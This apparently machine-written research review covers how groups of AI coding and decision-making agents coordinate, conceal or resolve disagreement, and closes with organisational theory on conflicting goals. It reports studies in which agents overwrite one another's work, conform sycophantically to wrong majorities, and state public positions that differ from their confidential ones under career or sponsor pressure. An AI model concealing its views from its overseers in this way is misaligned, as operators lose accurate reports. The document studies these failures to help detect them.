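The last row suggests that the agents could find a joint solution once they had both requests. But the researchers also told these agents to solve both problems together. This changed each agent's sub-objective as well as its information, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered more.

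When two agents worked in parallel on contradictory tasks, 58 per cent of the failures were cases where each agent's code passed its own tests but no way of combining the two passed both sets. An operator who checked the agents one at a time would have approved their work.

Taking turns avoids most of these failures because the second agent starts from the first one's finished code. But in 23 per cent of handoffs on contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote the first one's work, much as a transmitter follows the latest request. The first agent's request passed its tests in 37 per cent of runs with overwriting, compared with 73 per cent of runs without it.

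Showing agents the edit history doubled the rate at which they overwrote earlier edits, from 15 to 30 per cent of handoffs. The transcripts suggest that each agent judged those edits against its own request, took them for mistakes and replaced them.

### Locks and separate areas of code

Taking turns becomes slow with many agents, so engineers try to make agents wait only when their work overlaps. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested a system in which each agent, before starting, declares which parts of the code it intends to change. If two declarations overlap, the software makes one agent wait for the other. The test used 30 pairs of features from *CooperBench*, half with known conflicts, and each pair was run three times.

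| Rule | Both features work | Runs in which one agent waited |
|---|---|---|
| Always in parallel | 23.3% | 0% |
| Wait if the declarations overlap | 50.0% | 96.7% |
| Wait only for changes declared as certain | 22.2% | 40.0% |
| Always in turn | 50.0% | 100% |

The second rule more than doubled the success rate, but only by making agents take turns nearly every time, including in 93 per cent of the runs without a known conflict. Because planning took extra time, it was also slightly slower than always taking turns, averaging an estimated 188 seconds compared with 181.

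The third rule was better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, but it stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried to change code it hadn't declared. In 45 of those runs, the agent had declared a different part of the same file. Agents often discover what they need to change only as they work, so a lock that depends on advance declarations needs a safe way to extend them. The pairs come from only seven original tasks, so the exact success rates are uncertain.

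*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) also treats the problem as scheduling. Its planner gives agents separate areas of the code and sets the order for merging their work. Separate areas prevent two agents from editing the same lines, but one agent can still rename something that another agent's code depends on.

### A developer's account of a large run

Companies have run far larger groups of coding agents than these experiments did, but the evidence comes mostly from the companies' own reports. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, worked on a single project at the same time and wrote over a million lines of code.

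According to a summary by the software company ZenML, Cursor first had its agents coordinate as equals. This failed because locks created bottlenecks and the agents avoided risks. Cursor then switched to a hierarchy. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) explains that planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete.

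In one project, agents built a web browser over a week without human help. Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build...* that Cursor's chief executive said it "kind of works". All of these are Cursor's own claims, and the number of lines doesn't measure how well the code works. The agents on each project were building one product for one company, so the planners had to divide the work but didn't have to weigh one developer's request against another's.

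## When agents agree, has their disagreement been resolved?

When two coding agents report that their features fit together, an operator can check by merging the code and running the tests. An agreement about what to do is harder to check. If four agents all vote to approve a payment, some may still object in private.

### Asking each agent alone

To find out, researchers also ask each agent for an answer that no other agent will see. The timing of this private question matters. Suppose an agent would have rejected the payment before the discussion:

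| Alone, before | In the group | Alone, after | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Approve | Approve | Resolved, as far as this agent is concerned |
| Reject | Approve | Reject | Concealed |
| Reject | Reject | Reject | Contained, if a majority vote settles the matter |

Researchers can't tell the first two rows apart if they question agents only beforehand. They also have to give the agent the same information with the later private question as with the public one. Otherwise the answers may differ because the agent had different facts rather than a different audience.

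### An agreement that nobody reached alone

Vague remarks from colleagues can be enough to change a whole group's decision. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal et al., 2026) tested this with Phantom-Bench, a benchmark of 480 scenarios about financial compliance, content moderation, hiring, healthcare privacy and workplace safety. Four agents running on the same model each choose whether to proceed, block the case or send it for review, and the facts support one of these answers. In one scenario, a bank officer reviews a $5 million transfer for a new client whose paperwork is complete, but whose money passes through several newly created anonymous wallets.

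Each agent first decides alone. It then reads comments that hint at a plausible but wrong answer without reporting any vote, makes a public decision, and guesses what the others decided in private. In a further condition, it also learns what the other three really decided alone. As a control, the researchers replaced the hints with neutral comments. The table gives the percentage of right decisions for six of the nine models:

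| Model | Alone | After hints | After neutral comments | After private decisions are revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0 | 29.2 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 73.1 | 42.1 | 77.1 | 72.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.1 | 57.9 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 77.6 | 61.2 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.7 | 66.0 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8 | 59.8 | 57.2 | 56.1 |

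Hints lowered accuracy in all nine models, by between 12.7 and 47.8 percentage points. In 47.3 per cent of scenarios with Qwen-2.5-7B, at least three agents were right alone but at most one was right in public. Neutral comments did little harm to most models, so the hints themselves seem to matter. Llama's accuracy, however, fell slightly further after neutral comments than after hints, which suggests that any extra text confused it.

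Revealing the private decisions brought eight of the nine models back to within two points of their original accuracy. Most of the revealed decisions were right, so agents could have recovered by copying the majority. The recovery therefore doesn't prove that they had misjudged their colleagues and then corrected themselves. Qwen-2.5-7B copies readily, choosing the tempting wrong option 61 per cent of the time when colleagues openly recommended an answer.

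Depending on the model, agents were wrong in 56 to 77 per cent of their guesses about the view most of the others privately held. But Qwen-2.5-7B had the lowest error rate on these guesses and the largest fall in accuracy, while Gemini-3.5-Flash had the highest error rate and one of the smaller falls. Models must therefore also differ in how closely they follow their estimate of the group's view.

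The researchers wrote the comments in advance, so the four agents never talked to one another. An agent that changed its answer after reading the comments may have gone along with the group, or it may have taken them as evidence and changed its mind. Phantom-Bench shows that a unanimous public decision can be a poor guide to what the agents would have decided independently. Because the researchers recorded the private decision before the agents read any comments, it can't show how many agents would still have given their first answer if asked alone again.

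### Looking for the abandoned answer inside the model

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the activations of four open-weight language models to see what remained of an answer after an agent gave it up. Activations are the numbers a model computes as its layers process an input, and anyone can inspect them in an open-weight model.

The experiment uses factual questions that take two steps. To name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, an agent has to identify the country as Spain and then recall that Spain's capital is Madrid. The agent first answers alone. Then three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answers again. Nobody mentions Spain. If the agent now answers "Rome" but its activations still point to Spain, it is still working out the first step towards its original answer.

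The readout, called the Jacobian lens, uses the activations at the start of the second answer to rank the words the model is poised to use. Ni and Zou measured how often the unspoken step ranked in the top 100 of at least 128,000 vocabulary entries, then subtracted how often an unrelated place or institution did. A score of 0 means the unspoken step ranked there no more often than the unrelated one, and the maximum score is 1.

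A high score could simply mean that the agent had looked back at its own earlier answer, "Madrid", and inferred Spain from that. Ni and Zou therefore ran the test again with the earlier answer hidden. The scores below cover only agents that gave in:

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
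| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Even with the earlier answer hidden, all four models represented the right step while stating the majority's answer, so they must have been able to work out that step from the question.

Ni and Zou do not call this a belief, since a model may compute "Spain" because the question requires it, whatever answer it then gives. To see whether the hidden step could still affect the answer, they strengthened its signal in the activations. This restored the original answer in up to 41 per cent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8 per cent for an unrelated signal. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen model and close to zero in Gemma and Llama.

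A low score doesn't show that an agent was sincerely persuaded. In a check on separate questions, a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer whatever they thought. These statements clearly weren't the agents' own answers, yet the score was only 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 for the other models. The scores also depend on the cut-off. If the right step has to be among the top 10 words instead of the top 100, the main result for Qwen3.5-4B falls from 0.85 to 0.12, and the results for the other three models fall to zero.

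The questions were a narrow sample too. Each model could recall only 3 to 9 per cent of the available facts well enough for them to be included. In three of the four models, no agent gave in on a question about a capital city, so the evidence comes mostly from questions about people's birthplaces and universities.

When three copies of a model debated freely, counting these hidden answers instead of the stated ones didn't make the first round's majority vote more accurate in any of the four models. The readout may be more useful as a warning that an agreement should be checked again, at least for operators with access to a model's activations.

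### When withholding does harm

Keeping quiet does little damage if the majority is right. The risk is that a wrong majority never hears from the agents that could correct it. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of this risk with three main quantities:

- The withholding rate, *c*, is the probability that an agent states the majority's answer when its own answer differs.
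- The internalisation rate, *a*, is the probability that an agent that withholds also adopts the majority's answer as its own.
- The net correction rate, *γ*, measures how much voiced disagreement helps, after subtracting the changes it causes from right to wrong.

Take a very large group in which 100 agents have the right answer and nearly everyone else has the same wrong one. Let *a* be 0.5, so half of the agents that withhold lose the right answer. Suppose that each right agent that speaks up wins over 0.8 others on average, but has a 0.2 chance of being talked out of its own answer. The net correction rate, *γ*, is then 0.6. One round of discussion changes the number of right agents roughly as follows:

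| Withholding rate | Lost through withholding | Net gain from speaking up | Right agents afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 36 | 116 |
| 55% | 27.5 | 27 | 99.5 |
| 70% | 35 | 18 | 83 |

At 40 per cent, the right minority grows and can eventually overturn the majority. At 70 per cent, it shrinks. The turning point comes where the loss per right agent, *c* × *a*, equals the gain, (1 − *c*) × *γ*. Solving for *c* gives the critical withholding rate:

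*c*\* = *γ*/(*γ* + *a*) = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

Internalisation is central to the formula. If agents that withhold their own answer always keep believing it in private, *a* is 0 and the critical rate is 1. Discussion can then recover from any amount of withholding short of complete silence, because the right answer survives in private and can come out in a later round. If reconsidering is no more likely to lead to the right answer than to the wrong one, *γ* and the critical rate are both 0, and even complete openness wouldn't help.

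The derivation assumes a tiny minority in a large group where each agent sees at least three others. Real teams are usually small, and in a team of five, a single correct agent makes up 20 per cent. The formula is therefore better at ranking teams by risk than at predicting the exact point at which a team fails.

### Testing the threshold on hidden profiles

Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study how groups share information. Each member has some facts that the others lack, and the group can reliably find the best option only by pooling them. Mansuri and colleagues gave such a task to panels of five agents choosing between two job candidates. A shared briefing contains three points in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. An ordinary panel member also holds two private points for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker. It sees the weaker candidate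 ahead by 4 points to 3, so it picks the wrong one. If all five members are in this position, the pooled evidence favours the stronger candidate by 11 points to 8.

The researchers gave some panel members enough extra evidence to find the right answer alone. The panel then discussed the choice for three rounds, in which each agent published a recommendation and could share one private point. The researchers also asked each agent for its private recommendation in a separate call with the same information.

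Mansuri and colleagues count a round as withholding when an agent states the majority's answer although its previous private answer opposed it. The agent may not be concealing a disagreement, because its private answer could have changed in the same round, which the researchers record as internalisation. If *c* is the share of previously opposed agents that withhold, and *a* is the share of those that internalise, then about *c*(1 − *a*) of the previously opposed agents are concealing a disagreement. For example, if 40 per cent withhold and half of those internalise, 20 per cent are concealing a disagreement.

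Nine language models were tested under three instructions. The first asked for honesty and told agents that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". The second gave no guidance, and the third asked for cohesion and told agents to avoid friction with colleagues. Agents withheld disagreement least often under the honesty instruction and most often under the cohesion one.

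The researchers measured the gain from discussion as the panel's final accuracy minus the accuracy of a majority vote taken before the discussion. As the model predicts, the gain shrank as a team's withholding rate rose relative to its critical rate. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench, an independent set of hidden-profile tasks, and on a set of medical diagnoses. The pattern was unclear on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need facts from several documents, where the net correction rate was always negative and the critical rate was therefore zero for every team.

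A further experiment tested cause and effect by replacing the agents' public answers. When the software made every agent state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. When it published the agents' private answers, the gain rose for GPT-4o-mini but barely changed for three newer models. The newer models' public and private answers already matched, so there was little hidden disagreement to reveal.

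### Why reasoning made discussion less useful

Models that reason before answering withheld less often than the others, yet they stayed above their critical rate under all three instructions. Reasoning agents that adopted the majority's answer in public usually adopted it in private too, and this high internalisation rate lowers the critical rate. Turning reasoning off, or to its lowest setting in models that don't allow that, raised the gain from discussion in all six models tested this way.

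Judged by the usual comparison of public and private answers, these agents had resolved their disagreement, but often in favour of the wrong candidate. Most of the concealed disagreement came from GPT-4o-mini and from teams given the cohesion instruction.

Reasoning agents also made correction harder by tending to share evidence that supported their own recommendation and withhold evidence against it. GPT-4o-mini shared enough evidence more often, but was worse at drawing the right conclusion from it. It still gained more from discussion, despite being the weaker model.

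The mathematical model tracks only the agents' answers, not the evidence they share. This is probably why it underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong start, since these recoveries happened when agents shared private evidence with the group. An operator who wants better decisions should therefore ask agents for their honest opinion and for the facts that count against it.

### Sincere agreement on a wrong answer

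Language models tend to agree too readily with the people they talk to, which is called sycophancy. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy between agents. Among debates where the agents disagreed at first and at least one had the right answer, they counted how often the group failed to agree unanimously on that answer. On common-sense questions, two copies of Llama 3.3 failed in 86 per cent of these debates, and three copies in 49 per cent. These figures include debates that ended with the agents still disagreeing, so they overstate how often an agent abandoned a right answer.

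A small shared bias can also grow into a consensus. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with a model from physics that was originally about magnets. Count one answer as +1 and the other as −1, and let *m* be the group's average. In the simplest version, the average in the next round is

tanh((*Jm* + *h*)/*T*),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. *J* is how strongly agents conform, *h* is the bias each has on its own, and *T* is the amount of randomness in their choices. If *J*/*T* is above 1, even a slight lean grows.

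Suppose that 55 per cent of agents favour one option and agents have no individual bias. If *J* is 1 and *T* is 0.5, the share rises over the next four rounds to 60, 69, 82 and 93 per cent. If *T* is 2, it falls to 52 and then 51 per cent. In small groups the change between the two patterns is gradual, because chance has more influence.

Okawa varied *T* by changing temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's output is. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built investment portfolios, starting with a preference for American shares. At low temperatures they agreed on a heavily American portfolio within one or two rounds, and their returns were worse. Higher temperatures made the group more resistant to this bias, as did mixing agents with different characteristics. Asking each agent alone might not have exposed the problem, because by then every agent could sincerely have favoured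 the American portfolio.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared ten copies of a small model that debated one another with ten that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's. Debate cost more, using 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, and was no more accurate. In the worst case, agents adopted the most common answer among their peers 85.5 per cent of the time. On some tasks, the group's final vote often rejected a correct answer that one of its members had given.

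### Discussion also corrects mistakes

Despite these failures, operators can have good reason to allow discussion. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) tracked changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right across 6,925 debates on multiple-choice questions, each between three copies of one model. In 253 debates, a right majority at the start became a wrong one. The researchers calculated that skipping every discussion and using the first vote would have prevented 251 of these losses, but also 804 corrections.

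Average accuracy can hide this exchange. In one set of 200 questions, debate lowered GLM-4.6's accuracy only from 76.0 to 75.5 per cent, but six right majorities turned wrong and five wrong ones turned right. How often agents change their answers isn't a good measure of harm either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised answers at nearly the same rate, but Llama lost right majorities about four times as often.

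In a follow-up with reasoning models, agents that revised their answers alone ended with fewer right answers than agents that debated. Bertalanič and Fortuna found the opposite, but they used small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and teams of ten instead of three, so both results may hold in their own settings. An operator can find out which result applies by recording the first vote and counting how many right and wrong majorities the discussion changes.

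### Ways to bring dissent out

The simplest precaution is to collect each agent's answer before any discussion and store it where the other agents can't alter it. The operator can then show all the answers to the group, as in Phantom-Bench, or look more closely at cases where the final decision differs from the first vote. Li and colleagues' results are a reason not to adopt the first vote automatically.

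Letting an agent see its earlier answer may also help. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in rose from 8 to 89 per cent. But Llama gave in less often with its answer hidden, so this needs testing on each model.

Operators can also change the mix of agents. Yao, Shang and colleagues gave agents instructions ranging from "peacemaker", which puts harmony first, to "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree. Debates among equals went worst when every agent was a strong peacemaker. Combining the two roles worked best, because agents that never give way can't adopt a better answer. When a separate judge made the final decision, the judge's agreeableness made little difference.

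When one agent dissents openly, others who privately agree often stay silent. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, created groups of 20 agents and gave 16 of them a private opinion against a policy, such as a full return to the office. The other four supported it. After two rounds of discussion, a dissenter sent a message admitting serious concerns and asking whether anyone else felt the same way. YS counted the message as a success if open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. This happened in 48 per cent of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in no more than 26 per cent with any of the other seven models, and never with Kimi-K2.7.

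The message revealed only one agent's opinion. In Phantom-Bench, each agent saw the decisions of all three colleagues, which may be why revealing them worked so much better. Phantom-Bench also has right answers that agents can return to, and the policies don't.

These remedies all fail if dissent never reaches the agent that makes the decision, as happened when AI organisations left objectors off their emails. Private answers need to go to the operator or the decision-maker by a route the other agents don't control.

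### Concealed beliefs and concealed goals

Most of these experiments use questions with right answers, so they show that agents can conceal what they believe. They provide much less evidence about whether agents conceal conflicts between their goals. Revealing private answers would expose such a conflict but wouldn't settle it.

The closest evidence comes from *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs of agents discussed a promotion, support for a political bill, or whether to submit a research manuscript. None of these choices had a right answer, and each agent's role gave it a reason to prefer one side. At every turn, the researchers collected a public statement and a confidential one based on the same conversation. In some versions, they added a reason for one agent to avoid open disagreement, such as a future grant application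 that could benefit from publishing the manuscript.

The agent's public and confidential positions differed about 3 per cent of the time without that added pressure and about 40 per cent of the time with it, although nobody had told the agent to agree. The rate varied by model, from 9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to between 60 and 67 per cent for GPT-5.4 and above 90 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some confidential statements, agents gave career risk or dependence on a sponsor as their reason for going along. Adding context that strengthened the agents' original roles left the rate close to its starting level, so extra context alone didn't cause the increase.

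Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the confidential statement as evidence only that the model's answer changes with the audience, not of what the model really thinks. Even so, an operator who reads the public log would be misled about what the agent would recommend in another setting.

YS's policy questions have no right answer either. Depending on the model, between 64 and 94 per cent of the agents with an opposing opinion did not openly oppose the policy. This was partly due to their instructions, which included statements that they wanted to fit in and that most others supported the policy. Without those two statements, the range was still 52 to 92 per cent. But the scoring counted neutral remarks as conformity, and YS recorded private opinions only before the discussion.

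Agents in these two experiments didn't have to divide anything. In bargaining experiments they do, but researchers rarely check whether the agents privately endorse the result. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that the deals agents reached depended heavily on the opening offers and less on the value each agent was instructed to place on each item. An operator therefore can't infer what the agents' goals favoured from the terms of a deal.

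### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare each agent's private ranking of the possible allocations with the one it publicly accepts. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposes a related measure. It uses an agent's messages to reconstruct the value the agent claims, compares that with the value in its instructions, and counts cases where the difference changed the outcome in the agent's favour. To detect concealed disagreement, researchers would also need to count cases where an agent claims to be content with an allocation that serves its goal badly.

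Suppose that two agents share 100 hours of computing time. The instructions of one, a safety tester, give it 10 points for 60 hours, 6 points for 40 hours and nothing for 20. The pair agrees that the tester will get 40. The researchers then ask the tester alone to rank the three allocations, with the full conversation in view. Its answers could mean several things:

| Private first choice | Public statement | What it would mean |
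|---|---|---|
| 60 hours | "I would prefer 60, but I accept 40" | The disagreement is contained and visible |
| 60 hours | "40 is the best allocation" | The disagreement is concealed |
| 40 hours | "40 is the best allocation" | The agent has stopped ranking allocations by its assigned goal |

If the researchers looked only at the agent's answers, they would count the last row as resolved. But the tester's points haven't changed, so the agent may no longer be pursuing the goal the operator built it for. The test therefore has to include the assigned payoffs as well as the public and private rankings.

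The researchers would also need to ask the agent for a private ranking before the negotiation, to check that it understood its payoffs. They could vary the pressure to agree, as Mansuri and colleagues did with their honesty and cohesion instructions, and word the private question in several ways. To give the answer consequences, they could let the agent's private choice decide the allocation in some runs.

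The same rankings would help explain broken commitments, such as those in the purchasing game. If the agents that broke their commitments had ranked another allocation higher all along, the operator would need to address the conflict between the agents' goals. If they had ranked the agreed allocation first, better record-keeping might be enough.

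## How do the subunits of organisations share resources while their goals conflict?

A manufacturer's sales department does better when the warehouse holds plenty of every product, because it can fill any order at once. Its finance department does better when stock is low, because unsold goods tie up cash. Its production department would rather make one product for weeks than keep stopping the line to switch products. The three departments share a factory and a budget, and the firm may run for decades without deciding how much unsold stock it would accept to avoid one late delivery.

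In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March treated a firm as a coalition of people and groups who want different things. Members bargain over policies and budgets, and they keep reopening these bargains because no contract can cover every situation. *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) traces much of the economics of internal politics to this book, including its claim that people have goals and collectivities don't.

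Cyert and March thought that firms agree on little beyond day-to-day operations. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research in this tradition, quotes their view that the usual procedures for settling conflict "do not reduce all goals to a common dimension". The procedures contain the conflict between departments without resolving it, so the firm can still act. Cyert and March called this quasi-resolution of conflict.

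### Acting without agreeing

Local rationality means that a firm breaks its overall problem into smaller ones, and each subunit (a department or division) solves only its own. The sales department works out how to sell, and the production department works out a schedule. Each can make sensible decisions by its own measure even if nobody has checked that the two departments' decisions are compatible.

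This works best when subunits rarely affect one another, and firms sometimes reorganise to make them more independent. *Content and process* describes a conflict at Motorola, where headquarters and one division saw a new technology as an opportunity while an established division saw it as a threat. The two divisions competed for the same corporate funds and some of the same customers. Motorola eventually separated them so each could concentrate on its own technology. Their markets still overlapped, but they had fewer decisions to make together.

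The firm can't split up the warehouse decision that way because it has only one stock level. For this kind of decision, Cyert and March pointed to rules that require only an acceptable plan. Suppose sales needs 95 per cent of orders to leave on time, finance wants stock below $2 million, and production needs runs of at least five days. The planner can stop at the first plan that meets all three limits, without deciding how large a reduction in late orders would justify another $100,000 of stock. The drawback is that the firm may reject a better plan. A plan that got 99 per cent of orders out on time with $2.05 million of stock would fail finance's limit, even though the improvement might be worth the extra $50,000.

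Requiring every department to approve a decision also makes a firm more cautious than its departments. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) gives the example of two people who decide independently, each with a 50 per cent chance of approving a project. The project has a 25 per cent chance of going ahead if both must approve it, and a 75 per cent chance if one approval is enough.

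Csaszar and Eklund's method turns each person's score for a project into a probability of approval and combines the probabilities under the firm's approval rule. It then finds the score that would give a single decision-maker the same combined probability. For example, if the head of sales scores a project at 2 and the head of finance scores it at −1, a standard logistic formula gives approval probabilities of 88 and 27 per cent. If both must approve the project, it passes 24 per cent of the time, so the firm behaves like one person who scores it at −1.2. If either can approve it, the equivalent score is 2.3. Neither result matches the average of the two original scores, which is 0.5. Choosing who must approve a project is therefore a way of weighting the goals, as is choosing an allocation rule.

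Firms also attend to conflicting goals one at a time. When late deliveries become the most pressing complaint, the manufacturer pays for overtime and fills the warehouse. A few months later, stock exceeds the finance department's limit, so the manufacturer cuts production. Each department gets its way for a while, and nobody has to weigh late orders against tied-up cash.

*Content and process* cites studies in which firms reacted to poor results on a lower-priority goal only when they were meeting a higher-priority one. But this research makes the strong assumption that the order of priority is stable and undisputed, when departments are often fighting about that order.

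The last procedure is slack, meaning resources beyond what the firm needs to keep operating. If the manufacturer rents a second warehouse, sales can have its stock and production can have its long runs for as long as the firm can afford the rent. Pitelis (2007) explains in *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* that Cyert and March expected successful firms to accumulate slack. Slack eases scarcity and can also fund new projects that a tight budget would rule out.

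The theory doesn't predict very well which of these uses a firm will choose. Pitelis suggests that firms are more likely to use slack to keep the peace when their internal groups are hostile to one another and outside competition is weak, and more likely to use it to fund innovation when the groups get along and competition is strong. He admits that these conditions are hard to measure. Slack is also hard to rely on because it tends to shrink in bad years, when a revived dispute would hurt the firm most.

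### Bargaining that looks like analysis

In *Organizations* (1958), March and Herbert Simon had already described four responses to conflict. They differ mainly in what the parties assume about one another's goals:

| Response | Assumption about goals | What might happen in the warehouse dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | The parties share a goal and lack a good plan | They look for a faster supplier, so that less stock is enough |
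| Persuasion | Their immediate targets differ, but they share a more basic goal | Finance argues that sales also needs the firm to have cash |
| Bargaining | Their goals differ, and neither expects to change the other's | Sales gets more stock this season in return for less next season |
| Politics | Their goals differ, and so may their views of who should decide | Sales brings in the chief executive or a large customer |

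Problem solving and persuasion can resolve a conflict. Bargaining and politics usually leave the goals as they were.

March and Simon also predicted that managers would present bargaining as analysis. Open bargaining reveals that departments want different things and strains the hierarchy by making relative power visible. Managers therefore tend to treat disputes as technical problems and to stress common goals, even where few exist. In the warehouse case, finance and sales might trade concessions privately and then present a stock forecast that justifies the result, making their conflict of goals look like a settled question of fact.

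Cyert and March called what members receive for joining a coalition a side payment, and Gibbons stresses their point that many side payments are commitments about the organisation's policy. He gives the example of a business school dean who wins a working majority by promising to favour strategy over finance. Unlike a cash payment, this promise sets the school's direction. Gibbons also notes their impression that most managers spend more time managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world.

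### Routines as truces

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), described an organisation's routines as a truce. People do their usual part, and in return others don't reopen the question of who should do what or who should benefit. They may still want different things, but they keep to the routine partly because departing from it could restart the argument.

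In *When Truces Collapse*, Zbaracki and Bergen (2010) followed price-setting at a manufacturing firm where the marketing and sales departments had different interests and different information. The departments handled small price changes through a routine, without open conflict. When the firm considered a major price change, this truce broke down, and the departments fought openly over differences that the routine had kept in the background.

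Each small price adjustment put little at stake, so neither department had much reason to argue for its own position. A series of these adjustments was therefore poor evidence that the departments agreed about pricing. The study covers only one firm, so it shows how a truce can collapse but not how often this happens.

Adding goals can also weaken a truce. *Content and process* summarises work by Salvato and Rerup (2018) on new products that had to be both well designed and efficient to make. People who follow a routine tacitly accept the one goal it serves, and this truce broke down when the routine had to serve two. The organisation reduced the conflict by building routines that let people concentrate on one goal at a time, so development could continue.

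### The cost of pursuing many goals

Suppose a manager adopts a change only if it helps every goal, and a typical change has an even chance of helping each goal, independently of the others. Half of all changes would pass with one goal, 12.5 per cent with three, and about 3 per cent with five.

Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated a richer version of this problem in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (2009). Their simulated organisations searched for better combinations of choices while being judged on several weakly related measures. The search tended to stall because the decision-makers couldn't find changes that improved every measure. This got worse when the choices depended on one another.

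It helped when managers ignored some of the goals, gave different goals to different subunits, or pursued the goals at different times. The second approach closely resembles local rationality, and the third closely resembles attending to goals in turn. An incomplete list of goals could thus guide an organisation better than a complete one, so quasi-resolution need not be a failure to think clearly. But this result applies to firms with a limited ability to search. A firm that could easily evaluate every combination would have less reason to ignore a goal.

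Evidence from real firms is broadly similar. Obloj and Sengul (2020) studied French manufacturers that reported pursuing several objectives. *Content and process* summarises their results as showing that the more other goals a firm pursued, the less likely it was to improve on a given measure. This held for market share, costs and exports but not for revenue or profit margins, perhaps because those two depend less on the others. Firms choose their own goals, so some of the association might come from struggling firms adding goals to fix their problems.

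### Safety and profit in airlines

Replacing an aircraft model that has a poor safety record costs an airline money, so safety and profit conflict, at least in the short term. If airlines turned to safety only when profits were healthy, unprofitable airlines would respond least to accidents.

Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve found the opposite in their 2019 study of fleet changes. Airlines with low profits changed their fleets more after accidents than airlines with high profits did, according to *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious highly profitable ones*, a summary from INSEAD, the business school where both work. Gaba and Greve's explanation is that another accident could put a weak airline out of business, so the airline gives priority to the goal that seems more important for survival.

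An unprofitable airline might sell aircraft for other reasons, such as raising cash, but a need for cash alone wouldn't explain a stronger response to accidents. The finding also doesn't mean that unprofitable airlines are safer. INSEAD Knowledge's *How airlines manage conflicts between profits and safety* describes the practical question for an airline as how safe it can afford to be, and replacing its fleet is only one way of addressing that question.

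Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015) describes Peter Madsen's study of accidents at all large US commercial airlines between 1990 and 2007. Accidents were most frequent when airlines were hitting their profit targets, and less frequent when they were well below or well above them. Madsen suggests that managers near a target may pay less attention to safety without realising it. One plausible reason is that a small saving can decide whether an airline near its target reaches it, but matters less to an airline far below or above.

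The risks he compared were all tiny. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* quotes him warning against using the results to choose an airline, but he thinks regulators could more carefully watch airlines that are close to their financial goals.

These studies suggest that a fixed ranking of goals is too simple. The more urgent goal can change with the firm's position, and a threat to survival doesn't always make a firm work harder on the goal that outsiders care about. *Content and process* describes a study of firms whose governance was publicly rated. Firms with both poor profits and a poor rating were the least likely to adopt practices that would improve the rating. They presumably considered better governance less essential to their survival than airlines consider safe aircraft.

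Organisations can also attend to conflicting goals in turn, though it may take an accident to return their attention to safety. Safety News Alert reports on research co-written by Francisco Polidoro, who found that organisations oscillate between safety and other goals. After a serious error, they enter a period of learning and pay close attention to safety. That attention slowly weakens as other goals return, and another serious error becomes more likely.

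### Can internal politics help a firm adapt?

In *Bringing Politics Back In*, Levinthal and Pham (2024) used a simulation to show that political bargaining can help an organisation when its market changes. In a stable market, such bargaining may be a waste of effort.

Their firm has three divisions, each serving its own market. Headquarters chooses a shared policy, such as which core technology to invest in, and the measure by which it judges all the divisions, such as sales growth or net income. A division in a young market will usually look better on growth. Each division also makes seven policy choices of its own and gradually adjusts them to suit headquarters' choices.

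Levinthal and Pham compared two ways of setting corporate strategy. In the collective-interest version, headquarters reviews one of its two choices at a time and changes it if that would raise the firm's total performance, given the divisions' current policies. In the political version, each division supports whatever suits it, and its influence is proportional to its contribution to the firm's performance.

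When the three markets stayed the same size, politics led to worse results. Divisions that did well under the existing strategy gained influence and used it to protect that strategy. With severe goal conflict, the firm kept its randomly chosen initial performance measure about 85 per cent of the time.

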